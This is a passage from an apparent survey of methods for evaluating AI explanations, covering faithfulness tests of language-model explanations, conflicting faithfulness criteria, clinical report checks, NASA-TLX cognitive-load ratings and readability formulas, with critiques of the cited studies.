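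### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Erasure does not work directly on prose explanations, because their words are not part of the input. A developer can instead test whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 language models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

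Each model read a short description of a person, answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then found another record that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other language models, acting as observers, saw the original case and answer and predicted the first model's answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compared these predictions with the first model's actual answer.

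The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering three medical conditions, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Most of the altered cases were real records, which largely avoids the damaged inputs that make erasure hard to interpret.

The paper measures how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

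For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent, a gain of 7.4 out of a possible 26 points, or a normalized gain of 28 per cent. A positive gain is a pass, zero means that the explanation added nothing, and a negative gain means that it misled the observers. All 18 models passed on average, with normalized gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest gain, so a more capable model does not necessarily explain itself better.

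These fluent, plausible explanations therefore contained information about the models, but much of it was not specific to the model being explained. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the replacements produced gains of 28 to 33 per cent, about nine-tenths of the 30 to 36 per cent produced by the models' own explanations. A model's own explanation was consistently better, which suggests that it contained some information the replacements lacked.

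One possible reason is that different models decide such cases on similar grounds, in which case a borrowed explanation would be roughly accurate too. Another is that any sensible explanation makes observers less likely to predict a change when the model's answer stays the same. They made this mistake in 17 to 39 per cent of such cases without an explanation and in 12 to 20 per cent with one. A developer who runs this test should include borrowed explanations as a baseline, since it is easy to improve on no explanation at all.

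For the ten models with published figures, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In the pedestrian dilemma mentioned earlier, for example, GPT-5.2 justified driving straight on by the principle of not taking active measures, then broke that principle. The average gain also varied by subject. It was 43 per cent on diabetes but 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made the observers' predictions markedly worse. An average gain therefore gives little assurance about any single explanation.

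In the income task, education and occupation were associated with misleading explanations more than sex, race or age were. The paper concludes that the models mostly struggled to describe how they weighed relevant facts, and finds little sign that they were hiding bias. It did not test models with a reason to conceal how they decide.

### When criteria disagree

These tests may favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can happen even when every measurement is exact. Their model has four features, all present, and an output score of 20. They compare three explanations, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

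| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared error from using each feature's score to predict how far the output falls when that feature is removed. Each explanation scores best on one criterion. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, more than removing any other single feature, and the first explanation predicts all four falls exactly. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output from 20 to 1, even though features 1 and 2 are still present. Because the features work in combination, the importance of each depends on which others are present.

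Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight published criteria and argue that they disagree because explanations come without an exact statement of what they mean. Highlighted words could mean "the model needed these" or "these were enough for the model". Comprehensiveness is the right criterion for the first meaning, and sufficiency for the second. A developer has to decide which meaning users will infer, and should do so before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they can report whichever criterion makes their method look best.

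Some criteria also favour particular methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a criterion that checks whether the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input. Several methods pass automatically because they are built to satisfy it.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the stakes with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. By law, the notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved profile and dividing the difference in score among the factors.

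Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

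Dividing the points is reasonable if the notice is meant to apportion responsibility for the refusal. If it is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, the effect of changing one factor may be more relevant. But that criterion fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so none of the penalty is attributed to either problem.

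### Whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, concluded that developers could pursue faithfulness and plausibility at once, though researchers often assume that making explanations more faithful makes them less plausible. They compared six explanation methods on classifiers that labelled the sentiment of film reviews, the intent of short requests and the topic of newsgroup posts. They measured faithfulness mainly by erasure, and plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with a ranking from GPT-4. LIME and Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, did best overall on both.

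Their evidence on plausibility is weak. They used GPT-4 in place of experts and validated it against a single language-technology researcher on four sets of 74 to 86 texts. The methods' full word rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The stronger result was that LIME and Shapley values shared over 60 per cent of their top four words with GPT-4 on the reviews and requests. But these texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about half.

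The erasure results are more informative. GPT-4 saw only the text and the label, yet its rankings often scored as more faithful than those from methods with access to the classifier's internal numbers. For one classifier on newsgroup posts, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for attention weights. When a classifier relies on obvious words, an outsider can apparently guess much of what it uses.

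Other work has produced both outcomes. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) jointly trained a classifier and a component that selects rationales, rewarding faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. Their best version beat earlier methods by 33 per cent on average on a score that combined the three, though a combined score can hide a loss on one of them. *CAuSE* (2025), a system that writes explanations for classifiers of combined images and text, illustrates a trade-off with examples from three datasets. CAuSE's predictions matched the classifier's, but a rival version whose predictions did not match wrote text closer to the reference explanations. Matching predictions is only the weaker kind of fidelity described earlier. Stronger recent evidence comes from Dembinsky and colleagues, whose training made explanations more plausible without reliably making them more faithful.

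These findings are compatible if the relationship depends on what the model has learned. Words such as "enjoy" can be good evidence for both a classifier and a person, so the absence of conflict in film reviews is weak evidence that there is none in X-rays, where a classifier may rely on a printed marker.

### Checking a clinical report against the model

A developer can individually test some of the many claims in a prose report. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, did this for a model that predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Patients often have not had some of the tests that such a model uses, because scans for the protein amyloid are expensive and many people decline a lumbar puncture. A useful report has to state which tests are missing and whether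 obtaining one would change the prediction.

The study used records from 307 people who had taken every test. Kamalov hid each combination of four costly tests (an MRI scan, an amyloid scan, spinal-fluid measurements and a genetic test), ran the model, and then restored the hidden results to measure how much the prediction changed. A claim that a missing scan would not matter counted as wrong if restoring the scan changed the probability by at least 10 percentage points. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of these people, using the prediction and its feature scores.

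Some problems arose before the language models wrote anything. The prediction model needs a substitute value, such as the average result, when a test is missing. Depending on how the model handled missing tests, 12 to 23 per cent of the total weight in the feature scores went to those tests. Kamalov counts this as unfaithful, which is debatable. If the model used the substitute value, the scores may describe the model accurately while misleading a doctor about the patient.

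The written claims about missing tests were mostly wrong until the instructions became very specific:

| Instructions to the language model | Correct claims, three open-weight models | Correct claims, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 39% | 17% |
| Write a report, given a list of the missing tests | 27% | 6% |
| Fill in a template that asks about each missing test | 41% | 82% |
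| Fill in the template, then revise claims that failed the check | 69% | 99.9% |

The open-weight models claimed far too often that a missing test would change the prediction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to make the opposite error, sometimes dismissing tests that would have changed it. It was almost never wrong about whether a listed feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. It accurately reported the numbers it was given, but had to guess at the effect of missing results. A doctor reading the report could not have told which claims were guesses.

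The same check produced both the feedback and the score, so the 99.9 per cent figure shows that the model could correct a claim after software had flagged it as wrong. The check also needs the missing result, so a clinic could not run it for a patient who had never taken the test. The clinic could instead run the model on a range of likely results and report how much the prediction varied.

Automatic checking also had gaps. Kamalov's rule-based software was supposed to catch statements that got the direction of a feature's influence wrong. In one sample of reports from the open-weight models, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. The language model classified 12 to 14 per cent of those 8,615 as wrong.

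In a separate set of 50 reports, Claude Fable 5.1 marked 27 as containing a wrong direction or a misstated fact about the patient, and the software had flagged none of those 27. A physician reviewed the annotations and accepted all 50 unchanged. The annotations may have been very good, but seeing them may also have anchored the physician's judgment. Developers can test a checker more directly by inserting known errors into some reports and counting how many it finds.

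## Rating cognitive load

A faithful explanation can still be too hard to use. Developers often test for this by asking people to rate their cognitive load, the mental effort a task demanded of them. The ratings are easy to collect, but they cover the whole task rather than the explanation alone, and researchers use "cognitive load" to mean several different things.

### Cognitive load and workload

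Cognitive load theory comes from educational psychology. John Sweller developed it to explain why people learn more easily from some materials than from others, given how little new information working memory can hold at once. The theory divides load into three kinds.

Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. An X-ray with three overlapping abnormalities is harder to read than one with a single obvious abnormality, whatever software the radiologist uses. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for example when a heatmap covers the part of the lung the radiologist needs to see. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out when the model's heatmaps deserve attention. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that Sweller later stopped treating germane load as a separate kind and redefined it as the capacity a person devotes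 to intrinsic load.

A developer who wants an explanation to be easy to follow should mainly try to reduce extraneous load. The explanation cannot make the case simpler, and cutting the effort people put into understanding it could do harm. A single rating of total effort doesn't show which kind of load has changed.

The most widely used questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, comes from a different tradition, the design of aircraft controls. Engineers wanted to know whether a task would overwhelm a pilot, and they called what they measured workload. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers from CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), and found 22 terms for what the questionnaire measured, including workload, cognitive load, effort and task difficulty. Babaei and colleagues advise against using "workload" and "cognitive load"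 interchangeably, because nobody has established how far the two overlap.

### Calculating a NASA-TLX score

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. Five scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means more load. This reversal can confuse people.

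In the original version, the person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight. Suppose that a radiologist gives these answers after diagnosing a set of X-rays with the help of heatmaps:

| Scale | What it asks about | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
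|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking and perceiving | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | Success at the task (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 240 | 15 | 800 |

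The weighted score is 800 ÷ 15, or 53.3. The unweighted version, the Raw TLX, skips the pairwise comparisons and averages the six ratings, which gives 240 ÷ 6, or 40.

A gap of this size also occurs in real data. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had seven people complete the full version after reading a chart. Their average score was 51.8 unweighted and 65.3 weighted. A developer who compared a weighted score for one explanation with an unweighted score for another could therefore find a large difference caused only by the weighting. Yet only 16 of the 75 papers that Babaei and colleagues reviewed stated which version they used.

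Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Babaei and colleagues recommend the raw, unweighted version, citing a 1991 analysis in which the weights added little. They also object that the 15 pairs limit the weights arbitrarily, since no scale can count for more than a third of the total and a scale that a person never chooses drops out. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights because the weights show where each person's load came from. In their study, the full version raised the median completion time from 81 to 156 seconds and median frustration with the questionnaire from 40 to 70, but only 20 people took part. They quote Hart, who concluded that "it seems you can take your pick" because, across 29 studies comparing the two versions, the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

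The choice between raw and weighted scores can matter for desk work, where physical demand is nearly always low and pulls down the average. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people used scales from 0 to 21 to rate the work of designing criteria for a fair AI system. One participant rated mental demand at 20 and effort at 21, but gave the other four scales 5 or less. The resulting raw score was 8.2, below the midpoint of the scale, despite the near-maximum mental demand. If the participant had also chosen mental demand and effort most often in the paired comparisons, the weighted score would have been about 12.7. Publishing the averages for all six scales beside the total makes such cases visible. However, testing each scale for significance gives a developer six chances of a false positive.

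### Shorter and more specific questionnaires

Fred Paas's 1992 scale has a single item. People rate the mental effort they invested in a task on nine points, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". This takes a few seconds, so a developer can ask for a rating after every case and see which cases were hard, though the ratings don't show what made them hard.

Other questionnaires try to separate the kinds of load. Leppink and colleagues published one with ten items in 2013, and Klepsch and colleagues another in 2017. The Klepsch questionnaire has items about the material, such as "This task was very complex", and items about its presentation, such as "it was exhausting to find the important information". Babaei and colleagues recommend these questionnaires or Paas's item for studies of cognitive load, because they were designed for that purpose. The items on presentation are usually the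 most informative for an explanation.

### What a rating covers

All these questionnaires record how hard a task felt. The radiologist in the example had to read the X-rays, navigate the software, interpret the heatmaps and decide on each diagnosis. The raw score of 40 covers all of this, so it would be wrong to report it as the load of the heatmaps alone.

To estimate the heatmaps' effect on cognitive load, the developer needs ratings of the same task with the same model outputs but no heatmaps. If the score without them is 48, the heatmaps lowered the load by 8 points, and if it is 35, they raised it by 5. Removing the model's outputs as well would measure the effect of the whole system, which could be large even if the heatmaps contributed nothing.

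Ideally, the same people work through both versions on equally difficult cases, because one person may rate the same effort 40 and another 60. Half should start with the heatmaps and half without, since people get faster with practice and also get tired.

A rating also reduces the task to one number. If the radiologist gives one rating after 20 cases, it could reflect one baffling heatmap or 20 slightly awkward ones. Babaei and colleagues cite work that distinguishes the peak, average and total load of a task. Ratings seem to reflect all three, in unknown proportions.

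NASA-TLX scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Babaei and colleagues cite a survey of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, so a score of 40 is ordinary. Two groups of people who did nothing but wait averaged 12.0 and 14.8, so zero isn't a realistic minimum. Equal steps on the scale do not seem to represent equal steps in load, so a fall from 80 to 60 doesn't mean that an explanation cut cognitive load by 25 per cent.

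### An early comparison of explanation types

For *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 prospective physicians, mostly in their twenties, and analysed the answers of 246. Each participant judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19 in one case without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, in random order. After each case, they rated their mental effort on a single seven-point item.

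| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change to the image would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images with similar outputs | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other output | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Why the model gave this output | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

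People gave their most accurate and fastest answers with the explanations they found easiest. The last type in the table simply outlined the area the model had identified as relevant.

This result supports low-effort explanations less strongly than it appears to. The 49 per cent is what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, so the participants apparently could not read these X-rays unaided. The model was right on 96 per cent of its validation images, so if an explanation revealed the model's answer, participants could easily have copied it and usually been right. The study had no separate set of wrong predictions to show whether participants were checking the answer. Each type of explanation also came with only two images, one infected and one healthy. A physician reviewed whether the tasks were equally difficult, but with so few images, some of the differences could still come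 from the images rather than the explanations.

Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, with a p-value of 0.024. That p-value is far too large for a correlation this strong across all 1,476 answers, but it fits a calculation from seven points, one for the share of correct answers at each level of effort. The correlation therefore gives little indication of how well one person's effort rating predicts whether that person is right. The answers that people rated as taking "extremely low" effort were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that this could be due to chance or to "cognitive underload", in which people become careless because a task demands too little of them.

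Herm also combined the results into a score for mental efficiency, adapted from work by Paas and colleagues. In its basic form, the score is:

mental efficiency = (*z*<sub>performance</sub> − *z*<sub>effort</sub>) / √2

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Herm's version, which also includes time, gave 0.34 for the outlined area and −0.34 for no explanation. A positive score means that people did better than their effort would suggest. If performance stays the same and effort falls by one standard deviation, the basic score rises by 0.71. An explanation can therefore appear more efficient just because people stopped trying, so a developer should also report effort and performance separately.

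### Load in a breast-cancer study

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 working clinicians, about 60 per cent of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then used four versions of a support system, each adding something to the one before. After ten images with each version, they rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales adapted from NASA-TLX.

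| What the system showed | Change in mental demand | Change in stress |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis only | Reference | Reference |
| Probability of each diagnosis added | −0.04 (p = 0.82) | +0.21 (p = 0.19) |
| Suspected location of the tumour added | −0.18 (p = 0.26) | +0.39 (p = 0.015) |
| Areas of high and low confidence added | −0.11 (p = 0.50) | +0.21 (p = 0.19) |

The changes were measured against a version that gave a diagnosis without explaining it, so they exclude the effect of receiving a suggestion. None of the changes in mental demand was significant, and stress rose significantly only when the system marked the tumour's location.

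Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that this information took more effort to interpret, but everyone used the versions in the same order, so practice could also have lowered mental demand and tiredness could have raised stress. The significant result is also one of six comparisons, and a common correction for that number would require a p-value below about 0.008. Rezaeian and colleagues also say that the most detailed version increased mental demand, although their estimate for that version is lower than for the suggestion alone and only 0.07 higher than for the previous version.

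The study doesn't show whether the more stressful explanation helped or hurt diagnosis, because the researchers analysed accuracy by the model's confidence instead of by explanation type. They report that accuracy fell when the model was highly confident, and conclude that clinicians relied on it too much. Compared with suggestions without a confidence score, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower for high-confidence suggestions (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower for low-confidence ones (p = 0.675).

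The p-values for the two falls in accuracy may have been swapped, because the much smaller fall, for high-confidence suggestions, is reported as the significant one. In the same analysis of trust, agreement and time, the estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise. The accuracy estimates would fit that pattern only if the p-values were swapped. If they were, the significant fall was for low-confidence suggestions, perhaps because those images were harder, and the accuracy figures no longer support the conclusion about over-reliance.

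### Other meanings of "cognitive load"

Some papers use "cognitive load" to describe a quality of the text. In *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025) present a system that uses a language model to predict diseases and explain its predictions. They write that a good explanation must have a low cognitive load, but on their "Cognitive Load" scale of 1 to 10, high scores mean that an explanation is easy to understand and analyse. A reader who sees a cognitive load score of 8 without the instructions would naturally think the explanation was hard to understand.

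Three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five methods for qualities such as concise language and logical structure, rather than reporting their own effort after making a diagnosis. A language model, Qwen3-30B, scored the explanations from all the other methods. Shao and colleagues report 90 per cent agreement between the model and the doctors, but some of the explanations came from models in the same family as Qwen3-30B, which could have influenced its scores.

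Only the doctor can report how much effort they felt, but a language model might be able to predict it. Kuo and colleagues tested this with 162 people, who drafted emails, shopped on a mock website or talked to an AI agent. Language models predicted their NASA-TLX scores, and came closest when the researchers gave the models a human persona and had them carry out the task. But people and models responded to different sources of load, so a prediction could miss the feature that makes an explanation hard to use.

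Other studies ask people about their own effort, but with questions written for a different situation. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that chooses which data to show someone investigating a possible attack on a computer network. The 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion-detection system before, rated their load with eight items from the Klepsch questionnaire, including "The design of this task was very inconvenient for learning". They were classifying alerts, so they may have interpreted "learning" in different ways.

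| What participants saw | Average load (1 to 7) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 3.53 | 65.4% |
| Data chosen by the assistant | 3.36 | 86.5% |
| Data chosen by the assistant, which participants could change | 3.88 | 65.4% |

The assistant's choice of data raised accuracy by 21 percentage points but lowered rated load by only 0.17. A developer who looked only at the load ratings would have missed most of the benefit. Participants may have reported higher load when they could change the data partly because they were tired, since this version always came last. They saw feature attributions in all three conditions, so the study cannot show how much load the explanations added.

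Averaging the eight items also loses the separation between kinds of load, which is this questionnaire's main advantage. In one item, participants judge whether the task contained elements that supported comprehension. Unless the scoring reverses that item, an explanation that helped people understand the alerts would raise their average load score. Separate averages for the material, its presentation and the effort to understand would have been more useful.

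### The dispute over NASA-TLX

Babaei and colleagues reviewed how researchers use NASA-TLX and also tested whether it could detect a difference in difficulty. They analysed data from 98 people who typed sentences online using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the group they needed was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version.

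The hard version needed an average of 11.8 steps per character, compared with 5.6 for the easy one. Yet the average NASA-TLX score was lower for the hard version (48) than for the easy one (52), though the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). The scores also correlated only weakly (0.23) with scores on the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which covers 17 specific demands such as short-term memory and recognizing words. Two valid measures of the same thing should correlate strongly. NASA-TLX scores also correlated weakly with typing speed (−0.23).

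The hard version may have been easier than these figures suggest. Its steps took half as long, so a character took about 5.9 seconds on average (11.8 × 0.5), compared with 5.6 seconds in the easy version. Participants missed more chances to select a letter, but each miss delayed them less, so they may have had good reason to give the two versions similar ratings.

The design also made a difference harder to detect because, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge, each participant used only one version and had nothing to compare it with. The weak correlation between the two questionnaires could equally reflect problems with the other one, whose items cover faces, touch and the voice, none of which matters much for typing. Babaei and colleagues could not confirm that questionnaire's validity either, and caution that a single experiment cannot invalidate a scale.

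NASA-TLX did better on their other tests. Its six scales were reasonably consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.74). Scores were also nearly the same whether people had just done an easy memory task (49.9) or a hard one (50.6). This may mean that earlier tasks don't affect the ratings, but a scale that is insensitive to difficulty would give the same result.

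In the scale's defense, Kuo and colleagues cite independent evaluations over four decades that support its reliability and sensitivity. Critics treat the correlations between its six subscales as a sign of redundancy. Kuo and colleagues quote Hart's reply that the subscales are "all measuring some aspect of the same underlying entity". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo partly blame researchers who alter the questionnaire or leave out the weights.

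The scale's popularity is weaker evidence. Kuo and colleagues count 522 CHI papers that used it between 2006 and 2024, but Babaei and colleagues cite a suggestion that it spread partly because NASA had published it. Researchers may also choose it only because reviewers expect it.

The dispute matters most for validating an explanation when a study finds no difference in scores. If the same people do the task with and without the explanation, in a balanced order, and consistently report lower NASA-TLX scores with it, the task probably did feel easier. If the scores do not differ, the explanation may still have added or removed load that the scale did not detect, especially in a small study. "No significant increase in cognitive load" is therefore a weak claim unless the study could have detected an increase large enough to matter.

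### Why low load is ambiguous

A low cognitive-load rating can have more than one cause, even when it is accurate. Suppose two radiologists each read 20 X-rays with heatmaps, the model is wrong on four, and both radiologists score 25 on NASA-TLX. One catches all four errors because the heatmaps make them obvious. The other stops checking after a few cases and accepts all 20 outputs. From the scores alone, the heatmaps would seem to have worked equally well for both.

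Herm recognized this risk, warning that people given explanations may simplify their thinking and rely solely on the model. Unusually fast answers could also be a sign of this reliance. A misleading explanation may produce especially low cognitive-load ratings because it removes the doubts that would have led someone to investigate.

A high cognitive-load rating may come from a confusing layout or from careful checking. People can also work harder to keep their accuracy up, so two explanations that lead to the same accuracy may demand different amounts of effort. Babaei and colleagues add that load and performance can affect each other, since doing badly at a task can make it feel more demanding.

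As with expert ratings, developers can resolve some of this by reporting results for wrong predictions separately. When load falls, the explanation has probably made checking easier if people still catch the errors, or made them check less if they miss more errors. This requires participants to rate load after each case or after separate sets of cases, and they should not know which sets contain the errors.

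### Secondary tasks and pupil measurements

Two other measures do not depend on self-reported effort. In a secondary-task test, the person does something simple alongside the main task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. The test relies on the assumption that a demanding main task leaves less attention for the tone. If radiologists took 400 milliseconds to respond while reading X-rays without heatmaps and 550 milliseconds with them, the heatmaps would seem to have taken up some of their attention. Kuo and colleagues warn that the secondary task can itself increase the load of the main one. The developer should therefore include the secondary task in both conditions and not treat the resulting accuracy as typical of normal work.

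Pupils tend to widen when people exert mental effort, and an eye-tracker can record this throughout a case. The recording can show a brief peak in effort that a rating at the end would miss. But pupils also react to light, and a bright heatmap could narrow them regardless of effort, so the images with and without the heatmap need similar brightness. Kuo and colleagues also note that the equipment is not widely available and that researchers have not agreed which bodily signals are most reliable.

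Herm, Rezaeian and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all relied on questionnaires to measure load, so their results have no such cross-check. Singh and colleagues also recorded time, which some researchers use to estimate load.

Agreement between a questionnaire and one of these measures would strengthen the case that effort fell, but would not show why. A radiologist who had stopped checking the model's output would also respond quickly to the tone and show little change in pupil size. The eye-tracker's record of where the radiologist looked is more useful for identifying the reason. Someone who looks only at the highlighted area and then accepts the output has probably not searched the rest of the lung for signs the model missed.

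## What readability scores measure

A readability score estimates how hard a text is to read, usually from the length of its words and sentences. A short computer program can calculate it without the participants that cognitive-load studies need, so developers can score thousands of prose explanations at almost no cost.

### The two Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch, an Austrian lawyer who fled to New York in 1938, published the first version of his formula in a 1943 dissertation. According to Oxford University Press' *Reading, writing and readability* (2019), it took account of names, personal pronouns, prefixes and suffixes. The simpler Reading Ease score, which Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced five years later, uses only two averages:

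ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Most texts score between 0 and 100, but very long sentences can push the score below zero.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same two averages to estimate the year of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues fitted this version for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates, a standard reading test and passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the readers could fill in at least 35 per cent of the gaps. They then found the weights for word length and sentence length that best predicted the grades of 18 passages.

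Figures published by Kincaid and colleagues show that their new formula missed the measured grade by an average of 2.1 grades, even on the passages used to fit it, although they describe such formulas as accurate to within one grade. For example, the formula rated a passage on how rope is made at grade 11.8, while the grade based on the sailors' answers was 16.1.

Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) report in *Why Readability Formulas Fail* that the most respected earlier formulas took their measure of difficulty from the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of reading exercises that were not designed to test comprehension. None of these formulas was fitted to explanations of a model's decisions.

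### What other formulas count

Most other common formulas combine similar ingredients.

| Formula | Measure of word difficulty | Measure of sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning Fog | Share of words with three or more syllables | Words per sentence |
| SMOG | Number of words with three or more syllables | Number of sentences |
| Automated Readability Index | Characters per word | Words per sentence |
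| Coleman-Liau | Letters per word | Sentences per 100 words |
| Dale-Chall | Share of words outside a list of about 3,000 familiar ones | Words per sentence |

The formulas use overlapping inputs, so agreement among several of them is not independent evidence. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) found that readability measures correlate mostly with others of the same type. Dale-Chall differs most from the other formulas in the table because it checks which words a text uses instead of how long they are.

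### Two reasons with the same score

Suppose that a system could attach either of these explanations to a chest X-ray:

- "The model flagged this scan because of a shadow in the left lung."
- "The model flagged this scan because of a marker on the film edge."

Each sentence has 13 words and 16 syllables, so the calculation is the same for both:

ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × 13 − 84.6 × (16 / 13) = 89.5

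grade = 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (16 / 13) − 15.59 = 4.0

Both sentences should be easy for a ten-year-old to read, but they give incompatible reasons for the same output, so at most one can be faithful. If the model relied on the marker, the first sentence is false, even though it is plausible and has an excellent readability score. To find out whether the model relied on the marker, the developer would have to cover it and run the scan again.

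### What the formulas leave out

Neither Flesch score depends on word order, so shuffling the 13 words into nonsense would leave both unchanged. Word choice affects the scores only through word length. Replacing "shadow" with "bulla", a large air pocket in the lung, leaves both scores the same, although few patients would know the word. Replacing "a shadow" with "consolidation" lowers the ease score from 89.5 to 67.8, although a radiologist would probably find the sentence more informative. Kincaid and colleagues expected this problem in Navy manuals, where repeated technical terms would make a text look harder than it was for a technician. Dale-Chall would count "bulla" as difficult, but it would also count "consolidation" as difficult in a text for radiologists.

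The formulas also do not measure logical connections. Bruce and colleagues describe a schoolbook sentence in which a tree "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". An editor adapting the text to suit the formulas ended the sentence at "wounds" and began another with "It will grow new bark". This change lowers the passage's Flesch-Kincaid grade level from about 8 to 3, but readers now have to infer that the tree heals by growing new bark.

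The same edit can do more damage to an explanation. "The model flagged this scan. There is a shadow in the left lung." scores at grade 0.6, more than three grades easier than the original. But the edit removes the claim that the shadow was the reason for the flag, so both sentences could be true even if the model relied on the marker.

Readability formulas also do not measure layout, charts or organization, as Duffy and U'Ren (1982) point out in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*. Many explanations combine a short text with a bar chart of feature scores. A readability score covers only the text, so it would not reveal that readers had mistaken a feature score of 0.4 for a 40 per cent risk.

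### Tests against comprehension

Researchers have compared readability scores with readers' performance for decades, with mixed results. Bruce and colleagues cite a 1976 review by George Klare in which 39 of 65 studies found the expected relationship between the two. Among studies that measured comprehension instead of reading speed, only half did. In one early study, 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of instructions were. Instructions that the Reading Ease formula scored as easier tended to get worse ratings, with a correlation of −0.65, though nine texts is a very small sample.

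In *Assessing Readability Formulas in the Wild*, Crossley, Skalicky and colleagues had just over 50 university students read 12 short Wikipedia texts and answer three questions on each. Comprehension correlated only weakly with the formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid grade and the student's general reading skill together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores, and replacing Flesch-Kincaid with Dale-Chall raised this to about 10 per cent. The Flesch-Kincaid grade did not significantly predict reading time.

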